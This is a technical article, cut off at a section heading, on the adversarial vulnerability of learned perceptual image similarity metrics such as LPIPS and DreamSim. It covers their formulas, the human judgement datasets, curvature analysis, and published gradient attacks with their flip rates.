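# Adversarial vulnerability of learned perceptual similarity metrics such as LPIPS

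## What a learned perceptual metric computes and what it means to fool one

A perceptual similarity metric takes two images and returns a number meant to match how different they look to a person. A learned metric computes that number from a neural network's features, the values the network produces internally as it processes an image. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most widely used one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). A later metric, DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023), compares images as a whole. Engineers use such metrics to train and evaluate image generators, search for similar pictures and look for copies of protected ones. Small, deliberately computed changes to a neural network's input are known to be able to alter its output drastically, and a metric built on a network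 has the same weakness.

### Why pixel distances fail

The older way to compare two images is to scale their colour values to between 0 and 1, subtract one image from the other, and take the Euclidean length of the difference. This ℓ2 distance treats each value as unrelated to its neighbours.

A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values between 0 and 1. If it is covered in vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. The ℓ2 distance is then √12,288, or about 111, the largest possible between two patches of this size, although a person sees the same stripes. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, call the one-pixel shift the classic example of this failure. Blurring a faint texture whose values alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 into a uniform 0.5 moves each value by 0.05, for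 a distance of about 5.5. Brightening the whole patch by 0.05 gives the same distance but keeps the texture. Zhang and colleagues use blur as an example of a large perceptual change that changes ℓ2 distance only slightly.

### The LPIPS formula

LPIPS compares images using features from a neural network instead of raw pixels. The network is usually an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG. Each of its layers turns an image into a grid of positions, and each position has a feature vector, a list of numbers, one per channel.

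1. Run both images through the same network and keep the feature vectors from a handful of layers (five convolutional layers in the case of VGG).
2. Divide each feature vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's vector from the other's and multiply every channel of the difference by a weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
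5. Average over all positions in the layer, then sum over the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the normalised features of image x, ŷ₀ for those of image x₀, w for the channel weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l's grid:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

In the usual version, Zhang and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and learn only the weights from human judgements. VGG has 1,472 of these weights, one for each channel in the five layers.

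Suppose, in a toy case with one layer, one position, two channels and all weights equal to 1, that the feature vector is (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Both vectors have length 5, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is 0.96, which gives a cosine distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. With all weights equal to 1, LPIPS is twice the cosine distance.

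Now let the second vector be (6, 8). It also normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is zero, even though the raw vectors are 5 apart, compared with 1.4 in the previous case. Step 2 discards the strength of a response and keeps only its direction. If an image change doubled every feature at one position in a layer, it would add nothing to the distance there and could affect the total only through another layer.

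### Squared and unsquared versions

Papers that cite "LPIPS" do not all compute the same quantity. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) drop the learned weights, so they need no human judgements, and take the square root of the whole sum. Their distance is the Euclidean distance between two vectors, each holding all the normalised features of one image. Squaring it gives the formula above with every weight set to 1.

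The squared and unsquared versions of LPIPS rank pairs identically when their weights agree, but a threshold for one is wrong for the other. An unsquared distance of 0.5, for example, is a squared distance of 0.25. This conversion fails if only one version uses learned weights, because the channels then count by different amounts. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) mixes the two versions. It defines LPIPS by the squared, weighted formula but limits its attacks with an unsquared distance. It also takes from Laidlaw and colleagues the rule that people can notice a difference once LPIPS passes 0.5. According to the printed formulas, that rule belongs to a different scale from the one it is applied to. LPIPS values also depend on the network. The software that Zhang and colleagues distribute, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, has separate AlexNet and VGG versions, each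 with its own features and weights. An LPIPS value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the network and the form of the distance.

### The human judgements

The weights come from human judgments in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. A person sees a reference image and two altered versions of it and says which is closer to the reference. A metric's choice is the version with the smaller computed distance to the reference. The metric's 2AFC score is the share of questions on which its choice matches the human one.

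Zhang and colleagues collected such answers in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). It contains patches of 64 by 64 pixels, altered by distortions such as noise, blur, warping and compression, by small neural networks that leave typical artefacts, or by real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colourising. The patches are small so that they show little recognisable content and people judge their low-level appearance. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave 484,000 judgements, two per question in the training part and five in the test part.

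People disagree on many of these questions, so a metric's score on each one is the fraction of people who made the same choice. If four of five people prefer the first version, a metric that picks it earns 0.8 of a point, while a randomly chosen person would earn 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average. Across the six test sets, people score 73.9%, the ℓ2 distance scores 63.2%, and SSIM, a standard handmade metric that compares local image structure, scores 63.1%. Features from AlexNet, before any tuning of the weights, reach 68.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap between ℓ2 and people but still leaves plenty of room for ordinary error.

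The NIGHTS dataset of Fu and colleagues contains human similarity judgements of whole images. They gave the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "An image of a [category]" and grouped three images from the same prompt into each triplet. The images in a triplet differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects. Starting from 100,000 triplets, Fu and colleagues ran ten rounds of voting and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone dissented. The remaining 20,019 triplets each have at least six votes, all for the same image.

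This filter makes NIGHTS much cleaner than BAPPS, but also easier. It removed roughly four in five of the original questions, so a high score on NIGHTS means agreement with people on questions where people agree with one another. A 2AFC score of 96% on NIGHTS and one of 69% on BAPPS therefore do not show a difference between two metrics.

A choice between two images only ranks them, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice any difference. Both teams therefore ran a second test in which people saw two images briefly, one after the other, and said whether they were the same. This test is closer to the usual claim about an adversarial image, that nobody can see the change. Zhang and colleagues compared many metrics on both tests and found a correlation of 0.928 between the scores, so metrics that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

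### DreamSim

DreamSim replaces the classifier with three vision transformers, networks that cut an image into tiles and process the tiles together. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of the same idea, and DINO learned from images alone, with no labels. Each produces one vector for the entire picture. DreamSim joins the three vectors end to end into a single vector f(x) and computes

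$$d(x,x')=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

DreamSim's cosine similarity normalises features as step 2 of LPIPS does, but only once, over one long vector per image. LPIPS compares local features position by position, while DreamSim compares summaries of the two images. DreamSim can therefore register a change of pose or layout, and a sideways shift need not change its score much.

Fu and colleagues then tuned the three networks on NIGHTS. Write d₀ and d₁ for the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and let ȳ be 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. The training loss is

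$$\max\big(0,\;0.05-(d_0-d_1)\,\bar y\big)$$

If people chose the second candidate, the loss falls to zero once d₀ exceeds d₁ by 0.05. Until then, training increases d₀ relative to d₁. Fu and colleagues adjusted about 0.67% of the parameters using LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a large network. The three joined networks agree with people on 90.8% of NIGHTS questions before tuning and 96.16% after. Neither this loss nor the calibration of LPIPS includes images outside the triplets. The scores measure agreement on images that no one had optimised against the metric.

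The plain cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which any true distance must satisfy. For three feature vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighbours is 0.29, but the distance between the outer two is 1, more than the two steps together. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) restore the inequality in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* by taking the square root, which makes each step 0.54 while the outer distance stays at 1. The square root never changes the answer to a 2AFC question, but it matters for proofs that chain several distances together.

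### Two ways to be wrong

Kettunen and colleagues set two conditions for a metric that matches human vision. Condition C1 requires a large distance wherever people see a large difference. A metric violates it with a missed change, which is a small score for two images that look plainly different. Condition C2 requires a small distance wherever people find the images similar. A metric violates it with a false alarm, which is a large score for two images that people cannot tell apart. The ℓ2 distance violates C1 on the blur and C2 on the one-pixel shift.

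The failure an attacker wants depends on how the metric is used. Someone trying to upload a protected picture past a copy detector wants a false alarm, because the detector lets through any image it scores as unlike the original. A missed change matters when the metric itself limits what an attacker may do, as in the neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, which allows any change with a small enough LPIPS distance. Under that model, an image that looks quite different but scores as close counts as a permitted change.

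Both definitions use the words "large" and "small", but metrics have no common scale for defining them. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, point out that a 10% change in one metric's score is not equivalent to a 10% change in another's. They avoid this problem by testing whether an attack can flip a metric's preference. They start with a 2AFC question on which everyone asked chose the same image and the metric agrees, then perturb that image, too slightly for people to notice, until the metric prefers the other one. People's choice does not change, so the metric's new answer is wrong regardless of its scale. Croce and colleagues perturb the reference instead, because this changes both distances at once and resembles an attack on a content filter.

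A flip clearly shows that the metric's ranking of two images has reversed, but not how far the distances moved. If the distances start at 0.30 and 0.31, a shift of 0.02 in one of them can reverse their order, though the metric may still be nearly right about both images. This can happen even when people agree unanimously on which image is closer, because the metric's two distances may still be almost equal. The flip rate therefore depends on both the metric's sensitivity and the gap between the original distances, and measuring the distances themselves shows how far they moved.

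### Limits on the perturbation

An attack on a metric needs a limit that keeps the altered image looking like the original, and most experiments set this limit with a pixel norm. An ℓ∞ bound of ε lets each colour value change by at most ε. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it in a few.

Pixel distances can still be useful for bounding a perturbation, despite their flaws as measures of similarity. Although a large ℓ2 distance does not show that two images look different, as in the stripes example, a very small ℓ∞ distance is reasonable evidence that they look the same, because no pixel value has changed much. Experiments with people are needed to determine how small the distance must be. An ℓ2 bound is a weaker guarantee that the images look the same.

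The same ℓ2 bound, spread evenly, allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. Ghazanfari and colleagues, in R-LPIPS, test on BAPPS with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and an ℓ2 bound of 1.0, while Croce and colleagues use 4/255 and 3. On a 64 by 64 colour patch, an ℓ2 bound of 1.0 spread evenly moves each value by about 2.3/255. In the code of Fu and colleagues, DreamSim takes 224 by 224 pixel images with values from 0 to 1, so an ℓ2 bound of 3 spread evenly moves each value by about 2/255. The same bound would also allow an attacker to turn three black pixels white without changing any others.

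Pixel scales also cause confusion. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, so a bound of 4/255 means four steps on that scale, or 0.016 when values run from 0 to 1. Much network code rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, an interval twice as long. A bound of 0.03 on that scale is therefore 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 3.8/255, practically the same as 4/255. A reader who missed the conversion would take 0.03 to be nearly 8/255, twice the real bound.

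### How the attacks search

To cause a false alarm, the attacker searches within the bound for the perturbation that produces the largest distance between the original and its altered copy. To cause a flip, the attacker can search within the same bound using attack methods developed for classifiers. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) treats the 2AFC choice as a classifier with two classes, one per candidate image, and an attack then tries to make it pick the wrong class.

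The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would help, and takes a small step in that direction. For an ℓ∞ bound, each value moves by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, and any value that leaves the allowed interval is reset to the nearest edge. With a bound of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a value whose gradient always points upward reaches the limit after four steps and stays there, while another may move back and forth as the rest of the image changes. For an ℓ2 bound, the step follows the gradient itself, and the attacker scales down the whole perturbation if it exceeds the bound. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an earlier and cruder version, takes a single step of full size. APGD, which Croce and colleagues run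 for 100 iterations, adjusts its step size as it runs.

To produce a false alarm, PGD needs a little random noise added to the image at the start. The distance from an image to itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero there and PGD would not move from the unaltered image.

All of this requires the gradient, and therefore access to the network's weights, which is called the white-box setting. For LPIPS and DreamSim, this is realistic whenever a service runs the public version, because anyone can download it. With score-only access, the attacker can submit images and see the distance but not the network's internals. For this case, Ghildyal and Liu use the One-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them into new ones, and retains those that move the score in the desired direction. Transfer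 attacks don't need even the score. The attacker builds the altered image against a different metric whose weights are available and then tries it on the target, hoping that both networks respond to the same patterns. Ghildyal and Liu build theirs against the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

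## Why feature distances have blind and oversensitive directions

Gradient attacks on LPIPS work because pixel changes with the same ℓ2 norm can affect the score very differently. One pattern of changes can raise the distance thousands of times as much as another. Kettunen and colleagues measured this unevenness from the curvature of LPIPS very close to an image.

### The curvature of the score

Take an image x₀, add a small change v, and write f(v) for the LPIPS distance between x₀ and x₀ + v. Because the slope is zero at v = 0, the curvature gives the leading behaviour:

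$$f(v)\approx \tfrac12\, v^\top H v$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. It has one row and one column for every colour value. A 400 by 400 colour image has 480,000 values, so its Hessian has about 230 billion entries.

The network's features determine H. Let Φ(x) be the vector of all the weighted, normalised features of image x, scaled so that LPIPS is the squared length of Φ(x₀ + v) − Φ(x₀). A small change v moves the features by about Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each colour value. The squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv, so H equals 2JᵀJ. A direction that barely moves the features therefore has almost no curvature, however much it alters the picture.

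The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature along it. A step of length s along an eigenvector adds a distance of ½λs². Suppose a steep direction has eigenvalue 100 and a flat one 0.0001. A step that produces a metric distance of 0.01 has length s = √(0.02/λ), which is about 0.014 along the steep direction and 14 along the flat one. The flat step is 1,000 times longer. This ratio is the square root of the condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest), which is 1,000,000 here.

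On a 64 by 64 colour patch, a step of length 0.014 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.03/255, far less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. A step of length 14 changes each value by about 33/255, which people can usually see. An attacker can cause a false alarm by moving the image along the steep direction, where the formula gives a distance of 50 for a step of length 1, or a missed change by moving it along the flat direction, where the same step gives a distance of 0.00005.

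The quadratic approximation holds only for small steps. Two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of at most 4, so LPIPS with five layers and all weights equal to 1 cannot exceed 20, but the formula gives 50.

### Eigenvalues of LPIPS and E-LPIPS

We can find the extreme eigenvalues of H without storing the matrix. Power iteration starts from a random pattern, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result. The pattern gradually turns towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and each multiplication needs only derivatives computed through the network.

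Kettunen and colleagues applied this method around ten images to LPIPS and to E-LPIPS, their hardened version, which averages the distance over random transformations of both images. They divided each eigenvalue by the metric's mean eigenvalue to remove differences of scale. The mean eigenvalue equals the average curvature over random directions, so a scaled eigenvalue of 4,540 means that LPIPS rises 4,540 times as much in that direction as it does on average for a random step of the same length.

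| Mean over 10 images | LPIPS | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4,540 | 375 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.0000055 | 0.0086 |
| Condition number | 112,000,000 | 25,600 |
| Variance of the eigenvalues | 422 | 11.6 |

For the same small LPIPS distance, an image can move about 10,600 times farther along the metric's flattest direction than along its steepest. For E-LPIPS, the ratio is about 160. These ratios are the square roots of the condition numbers.

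The variance of the eigenvalues shows how few directions carry most of the curvature. The participation ratio, a standard count of effective directions, is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. With a mean eigenvalue of 1, LPIPS's variance of 422 gives roughly 1,100 effective directions out of 480,000, and E-LPIPS's variance of 11.6 gives roughly 38,000. Random noise spreads over all 480,000 directions and almost never lines up with the steep ones, so a metric can be stable under noise and still fail badly under attack.

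The smallest eigenvalues are less certain than the largest. Kettunen and colleagues computed them on 64 by 64 images, using a weakened E-LPIPS with a fixed set of 256 transformations and no dropout (randomly switching off features). The results improved as they enlarged the set, so the full E-LPIPS is probably better conditioned than the table shows. The change of image size may also explain why the table's largest LPIPS eigenvalue divided by its smallest is about 820 million, not the printed 112 million. The sample is only ten images, but the gaps are much larger than the sampling error. Allowing two standard deviations either way, the largest eigenvalue of LPIPS is still 7 to 17 times that of E-LPIPS.

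Matrix algebra explains why averaging helps. Suppose that flipping an image swapped the steep and flat directions of the earlier example. The average of the two Hessians would then have an eigenvalue of about 50 in both directions, and so a condition number of 1. Real transformations don't swap directions so neatly, but the largest eigenvalue of an average never exceeds the average of the largest eigenvalues, and the smallest never falls below the average of the smallest.

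### Whether people share the same directions

Human vision is also more sensitive to some distortions than to others, so a large condition number is not a fault in itself. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) compares two distortions of one photograph with nearly the same pixel error. On a scale from 0 to 9, where higher is better, people rated the version with heavy JPEG compression 1.66 and the version with colour noise 4.47. The paper's metric, the Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), also gives the compressed version a larger distance from the original, 0.516 compared with 0.129 for the noisy one. The metric compares early features of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, using only the 64 of 384 feature directions that most affect the network's final output. Most of the change that colour noise causes in the features is in the discarded directions.

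The same selection creates blind spots. The main term of JLD uses 64 numbers for each tile of 14 by 14 pixels, and a tile has 588 colour values. At least 89% of pixel directions therefore leave that term unchanged to first order, on any image. Saini and colleagues built perturbations aimed at these directions for eight images. JLD's main term scored these perturbations only 1.23 times as high as random noise of equal pixel error, while LPIPS with VGG scored them 14.5 times as high. Perturbations built to raise the main term scored 134 times as high as random noise on that term, but only 1.23 times as high on LPIPS. The two metrics have different blind directions, but this test cannot show which is closer to human vision because it compares them only with each other. JLD also has the highest average correlation with human ratings among the metrics in the paper, so a metric can agree well with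 people on ordinary distortions and still have a very large blind region. Saini and colleagues warn that optimising directly against the main term can exploit it.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested the extreme directions on people. For six photographs, they computed the patterns that should be most and least noticeable according to each of several VGG16 layers. These are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Ten observers saw the original and a distorted copy one after the other and chose the more distorted one. Varying the pattern's strength gave each observer's threshold, the strength at which they were right 75% of the time. If a layer matched human vision, the ratio of the two patterns' thresholds would be the square root of the ratio of the eigenvalues, as in the earlier example.

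The early layers of VGG16 did moderately well. The deeper the layer, the more easily people saw the patterns that were supposed to be least noticeable. A distance computed from those deeper layers would tend to miss changes that people can see.

Fitting the layers to human ratings did not fix this. Berardino and colleagues weighted all the convolutional layers of VGG16 to match a database of quality ratings, much as Zhang and colleagues weight the channels of LPIPS. On held-out ratings, this version reached a correlation of 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 of a 12-parameter model of early vision. But the small model was much better at predicting 19 observers' thresholds for detecting the extreme patterns, and the fitted VGG16 did somewhat worse than the network's own early layers. Ratings of ordinary distortions constrain a metric very little in directions that ordinary distortions seldom take.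 *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test uses only the two extreme eigenvectors, so it cannot separate models that agree there and differ in between.

### Are metrics harder to fool than classifiers?

Kettunen and colleagues found that averaging over random transformations made LPIPS much harder to attack, although the same defence does not protect image classifiers from an attacker who knows about it. They attribute the difference to the fact that an attack on a metric has to modify all the hidden features, while an attack on a classifier has to change only the output layer. They call their evidence preliminary and claim no theoretical guarantee.

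Adding layers can make missed changes harder to produce, because the attacker must alter the picture while holding every feature near its original value, and each layer adds constraints. In terms of the Hessian, each layer contributes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so adding one cannot lower either the smallest or the largest eigenvalue of the total. Extra layers therefore offer no protection against false alarms, where the attacker is free to change whichever features move most easily.

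A flip is easier still. Suppose the attacker perturbs the reference r in a 2AFC question with candidates a and b. For any metric that is a squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors, the difference between the two distances is

$$\|\Phi(r)-\Phi(a)\|^2-\|\Phi(r)-\Phi(b)\|^2 = 2\,\Phi(r)\cdot\big(\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)\big)+c$$

where c does not depend on r. The answer flips when one weighted sum of the reference's features crosses a threshold. A linear classifier on top of the network computes exactly this kind of sum, so for flips the supposed advantage over classifiers disappears.

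A metric that compares few features is not necessarily easy to fool. Croce and colleagues tested metrics that use only a network's final embedding. On NIGHTS, under an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 0.5% for DreamSim, from 90.2% to 1.1% for DINO, and from 87.2% to 0.0% for a CLIP encoder. But when they retrained the same CLIP architecture on adversarial images, it kept 81.9% accuracy under the same attack, using the same kind of embedding. R-LPIPS, which compares several layers of AlexNet and was also adversarially trained, kept only 16.2%.

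Those last two metrics also differ in training method and architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of using more layers. That would require comparing plain LPIPS with plain CLIP, and Croce and colleagues did not include plain LPIPS. However, Kettunen and colleagues easily broke plain LPIPS even though it compares five layers. The features' sensitivity to small changes appears to matter far more than their number.

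### The geometry of robust feature spaces

Adversarial training cannot remove all blind directions from a final embedding. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an encoder reduces it to 2,048 features, at least 98.6% of pixel directions have no first-order effect on the features. Training can change how strongly the remaining directions affect the features, and how the features respond to larger changes to the image.

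In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) moved images in 2,048 random directions, at 17 step lengths from 0.01 to 100, and compared the squared movement of the features with the Jacobian's prediction. In every trained encoder, the prediction held for small steps. As the steps grew, the features moved further than predicted, and this excess peaked at an intermediate step length before declining. Networks with random weights showed no such peak. For ordinary encoders, a Hessian measured at the image therefore tends to understate the response to medium-sized steps.

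In adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the predicted squared response was about 2,000 times smaller, which makes the response about 45 times smaller in length. The peak moved out to steps 10 to 30 times longer, and it grew with the strength of the training. These encoders respond very little to small changes to the image and more strongly to larger ones, so a small Hessian is weaker evidence about large perturbations than it seems.

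The 2,000-fold reduction is also an average over random directions, so it is a reduction in the mean eigenvalue. Kettunen and colleagues divide by this mean because scaling down all of a metric's features shrinks it without changing any ranking. The result does not establish that adversarial training lowers the condition number, and attackers do not choose directions at random.

Croce and colleagues illustrated blind directions by starting from a plain grey image and changing its pixels to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise that looked nothing like the photograph, an extreme case of an encoder missing a visible change. With their adversarially trained CLIP, the result was a recognisable version of the photograph's content. Both encoders discard most pixel directions, but in the examples shown, images that the robust encoder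 maps close together look more alike to people.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, build a metric on this property. At each image x they add up the curvature from several layers of an adversarially trained network:

$$G_R(x)=\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\,J_k(x)^\top J_k(x)$$

Here J_k is the Jacobian of layer k and N_k is the number of values in that layer. Apart from a constant factor, this is the Hessian that LPIPS would have without its normalisation and learned weights. Zaher and colleagues use the metric to look for the smallest meaningful change to a picture that alters a classifier's decision. They argue that the same search with pixel distances or ordinary classifier features tends to produce an adversarial image, which meets the search criteria without changing anything meaningful. They report better results than earlier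 methods on three image datasets. Their method also restricts the search to pictures that an image generator can produce and starts it from a real example of the target class, so the robust metric may account for only part of the improvement.

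## Attacks on the metric with full access to its network

The curvature of LPIPS describes how the metric behaves very close to an image. Kettunen and colleagues also tested whether its flat and steep directions cause errors over larger distances. They ran one attack to find missed changes and another to find false alarms. Both follow the metric's gradient through its network using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. They tested the attacks on 30 photographs from OpenImages, a large public collection, and on two versions of LPIPS. One version uses VGG and the other uses SqueezeNet, a small image classifier.

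### Missed changes and false alarms in LPIPS

The missed-change attack starts with a source image a and a quite different target image b. It looks for the image x that is as close as possible to b in pixel values while LPIPS still scores it as close to a:

$$\min_x \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

The limit ε is the LPIPS distance between a and a slightly noisy copy of a, called the anchor. If LPIPS matched human vision, x could not come to look much like b without breaking the limit. In practice, x's ℓ2 distance from a was on average 16.2 times the anchor's for LPIPS with VGG, and 15.2 times for LPIPS with SqueezeNet. If the anchor's noise typically changed each value by 2 brightness levels out of 255, x would differ from a by about 32 levels.

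A large ℓ2 distance alone does not prove that the metric missed a visible change, since the shifted stripes also have a large ℓ2 distance. This attack, however, pulls x towards a different picture, so much of the distance should come from new content. Kettunen and colleagues describe the resulting images as wildly different from their sources and show examples, but they did not test this with observers.

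LPIPS grows with the square of a small step, so a path 16.2 times as long as the noise at the same LPIPS distance has about 1/262 of the curvature. The smallest LPIPS eigenvalue that Kettunen and colleagues measured is about 1/180,000 of the mean, which would allow a step more than 400 times as long as the noise. The attack falls short of that because it has to move towards b, which is rarely the flattest direction, and because the quadratic approximation fails over long distances. An attack with no target image might get farther.

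The false-alarm attack has no target image. It raises the LPIPS distance as far as possible while the image stays within a small ℓ2 distance of the original:

$$\max_x\; d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon$$

Kettunen and colleagues divided the resulting distance by the mean LPIPS distance between different images in the dataset. The attacked copies reached 3.12 times that mean with VGG and 1.74 times with SqueezeNet. Copies that looked highly similar to the original were therefore further from it in LPIPS distance than an unrelated photograph is on average. The choice of network made little difference to the visible changes that LPIPS missed, but the inflated distances for similar-looking copies were nearly twice as large with VGG as with SqueezeNet.

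### Flipping LPIPS's answers

Ghildyal and Liu ran a much larger test on the validation part of BAPPS. They kept the 12,227 questions, out of 36,344, on which all five people had chosen the same image. On these, LPIPS with AlexNet gave the human answer 92.4% of the time.Let s_a be the distance from the reference to the attacked candidate, the one that the metric scores as closer, and s_o the distance to the other. The attack maximises

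$$J=\left(\frac{s_o}{s_o+s_a}-1\right)^2=\left(\frac{s_a}{s_o+s_a}\right)^2$$

If s_a is 0.1 and s_o is 0.4, J is 0.04. The metric's answer flips when s_a exceeds s_o, which is also when J exceeds 0.25.

The attack raises s_a until it exceeds s_o, which stays fixed. The second form of J shows that J rises whenever s_a does, so their gradients point in the same direction. PGD with an ℓ∞ bound uses only the signs of the gradient, so maximising J produces the same steps as maximising s_a, which is simpler. This explains why Ghildyal and Liu got similar results when they used s_a alone as the objective.

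Ghildyal and Liu started PGD from a zero perturbation and ran it for up to about 30 rounds, with steps of 0.001 and a bound of 0.03, stopping as soon as s_a passed s_o. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the bound is 3.8 brightness levels out of 255. Thirty steps of 0.001 add up to 0.03, so a pixel value reaches the bound only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. This makes the attack weaker than the bound allows. When they raised the step size to 0.00375, the flip rate rose from 78% to 88% for LPIPS with AlexNet and from 88% to 94% for LPIPS with VGG.

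The table gives the results for the original step size. DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) compares summary measures of a network's features over the whole image, and WaDIQaM-FR is another neural-network quality metric. The gap is the mean absolute difference between the metric's two distances before the attack.

| Metric | Flipped, metric had agreed with people | Flipped, metric had disagreed | Gap, agreed | Gap, disagreed |
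|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ2 | 24% | 49% | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| SSIM | 54% | 79% | 0.114 | 0.054 |
| DISTS | 21% | 68% | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 99% | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 100% | 0.174 | 0.037 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 100% | 100% | 0.231 | 0.064 |

The first column of flip rates matters most because it covers cases where the metric had agreed with people, so each flip is a new error. Where the metric had disagreed with people, a flip makes it give the human answer, which shows only that the score is easy to move. Harmful flips alone reduced LPIPS with AlexNet from 92% correct to 20%, and to 11% with the largest step size that Ghildyal and Liu tried.

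The perturbations were small, with a root mean square change (a kind of average that gives more weight to large changes) of 1.3 brightness levels for LPIPS with AlexNet and 1.0 with VGG. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible. Their loop never rounds the image to whole brightness levels. Each step is only 0.13 of a level, and an ordinary image file cannot store changes that small, so some of the flips might be lost when the image is saved.

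### Why close questions flip first

To flip an answer, the attack has to close the gap m between s_o and s_a. For a small ℓ∞ bound ε, it can raise s_a by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, written ‖∇s_a‖₁. The bound needed for a flip is therefore roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{m}{\|\nabla s_a\|_1}$$

If two questions have equally steep gradients, the one with half the gap between its candidates' scores needs half the perturbation to flip. Everyone agreed on the answers to the selected questions, so when a metric got one wrong, it had usually scored the two candidates almost equally. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the gap on the questions it got wrong was one seventh of the gap on the others. FGSM, the single-step attack, flipped the wrongly answered questions with a mean bound of 0.004, compared with 0.018 for the others. These averages include only questions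 that flipped within FGSM's limit of 0.05, so they leave out the ones that were hardest to flip.

The gap cannot explain the differences in flip rate between metrics, because each metric has its own scale. WaDIQaM-FR has the largest gap in the table but also the highest flip rate, because its gradient is steep enough to outweigh the gap.

Pixel ℓ2 is a useful baseline because it has no network to exploit. An attacker raises it by moving every value away from the reference, and the direction for each value never changes, so repeated steps don't help. With the same bound of 0.03, FGSM flipped 25% of the answers that ℓ2 had got right, and PGD flipped 24%. For LPIPS with AlexNet, FGSM flipped 50% and PGD flipped 78%. PGD flipped more because the network's gradient changes as the image moves, and PGD recomputes it at every step. The ℓ2 flips come from questions that were close to a tie in pixel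 distance, while the additional flips for LPIPS come mostly from the network.

Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other sets of human judgements. They took 1,381 questions from the test set of PieAPP, an earlier learned metric, keeping only those on which more than 85% of people preferred the same image. They also used 5,220 questions from CLIC, a competition for image compression methods. The table gives flip rates for answers the metric had got right.

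| Metric | PieAPP, 64 × 64 | PieAPP, 256 × 256 | CLIC, 256 × 256 | CLIC, 768 × 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ2 | 14% | 6% | 99.5% | 80% |
| SSIM | 43% | 37% | 100% | 98% |
| DISTS | 12% | 4% | 87% | 33% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 85% | 73% | 100% | 99.7% |

DISTS looks robust on PieAPP and fragile on small CLIC images. But pixel ℓ2 also flips on nearly every CLIC question at that size, which suggests that the two candidates are usually nearly tied. Ghildyal and Liu give a similar explanation, since they had chosen the PieAPP questions for their clear answers. A flip rate of 87% on CLIC therefore reflects the choice of questions as much as the weakness of DISTS. At the largest size, DISTS flips much less often than ℓ2.

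For the same reason, PieAPP is the better test of LPIPS. Its questions have clear answers, and at 256 × 256 LPIPS flips on 73% of them while pixel ℓ2 flips on only 6%, a difference too large for near-ties to explain.

### Lowering a distance and moving pixels

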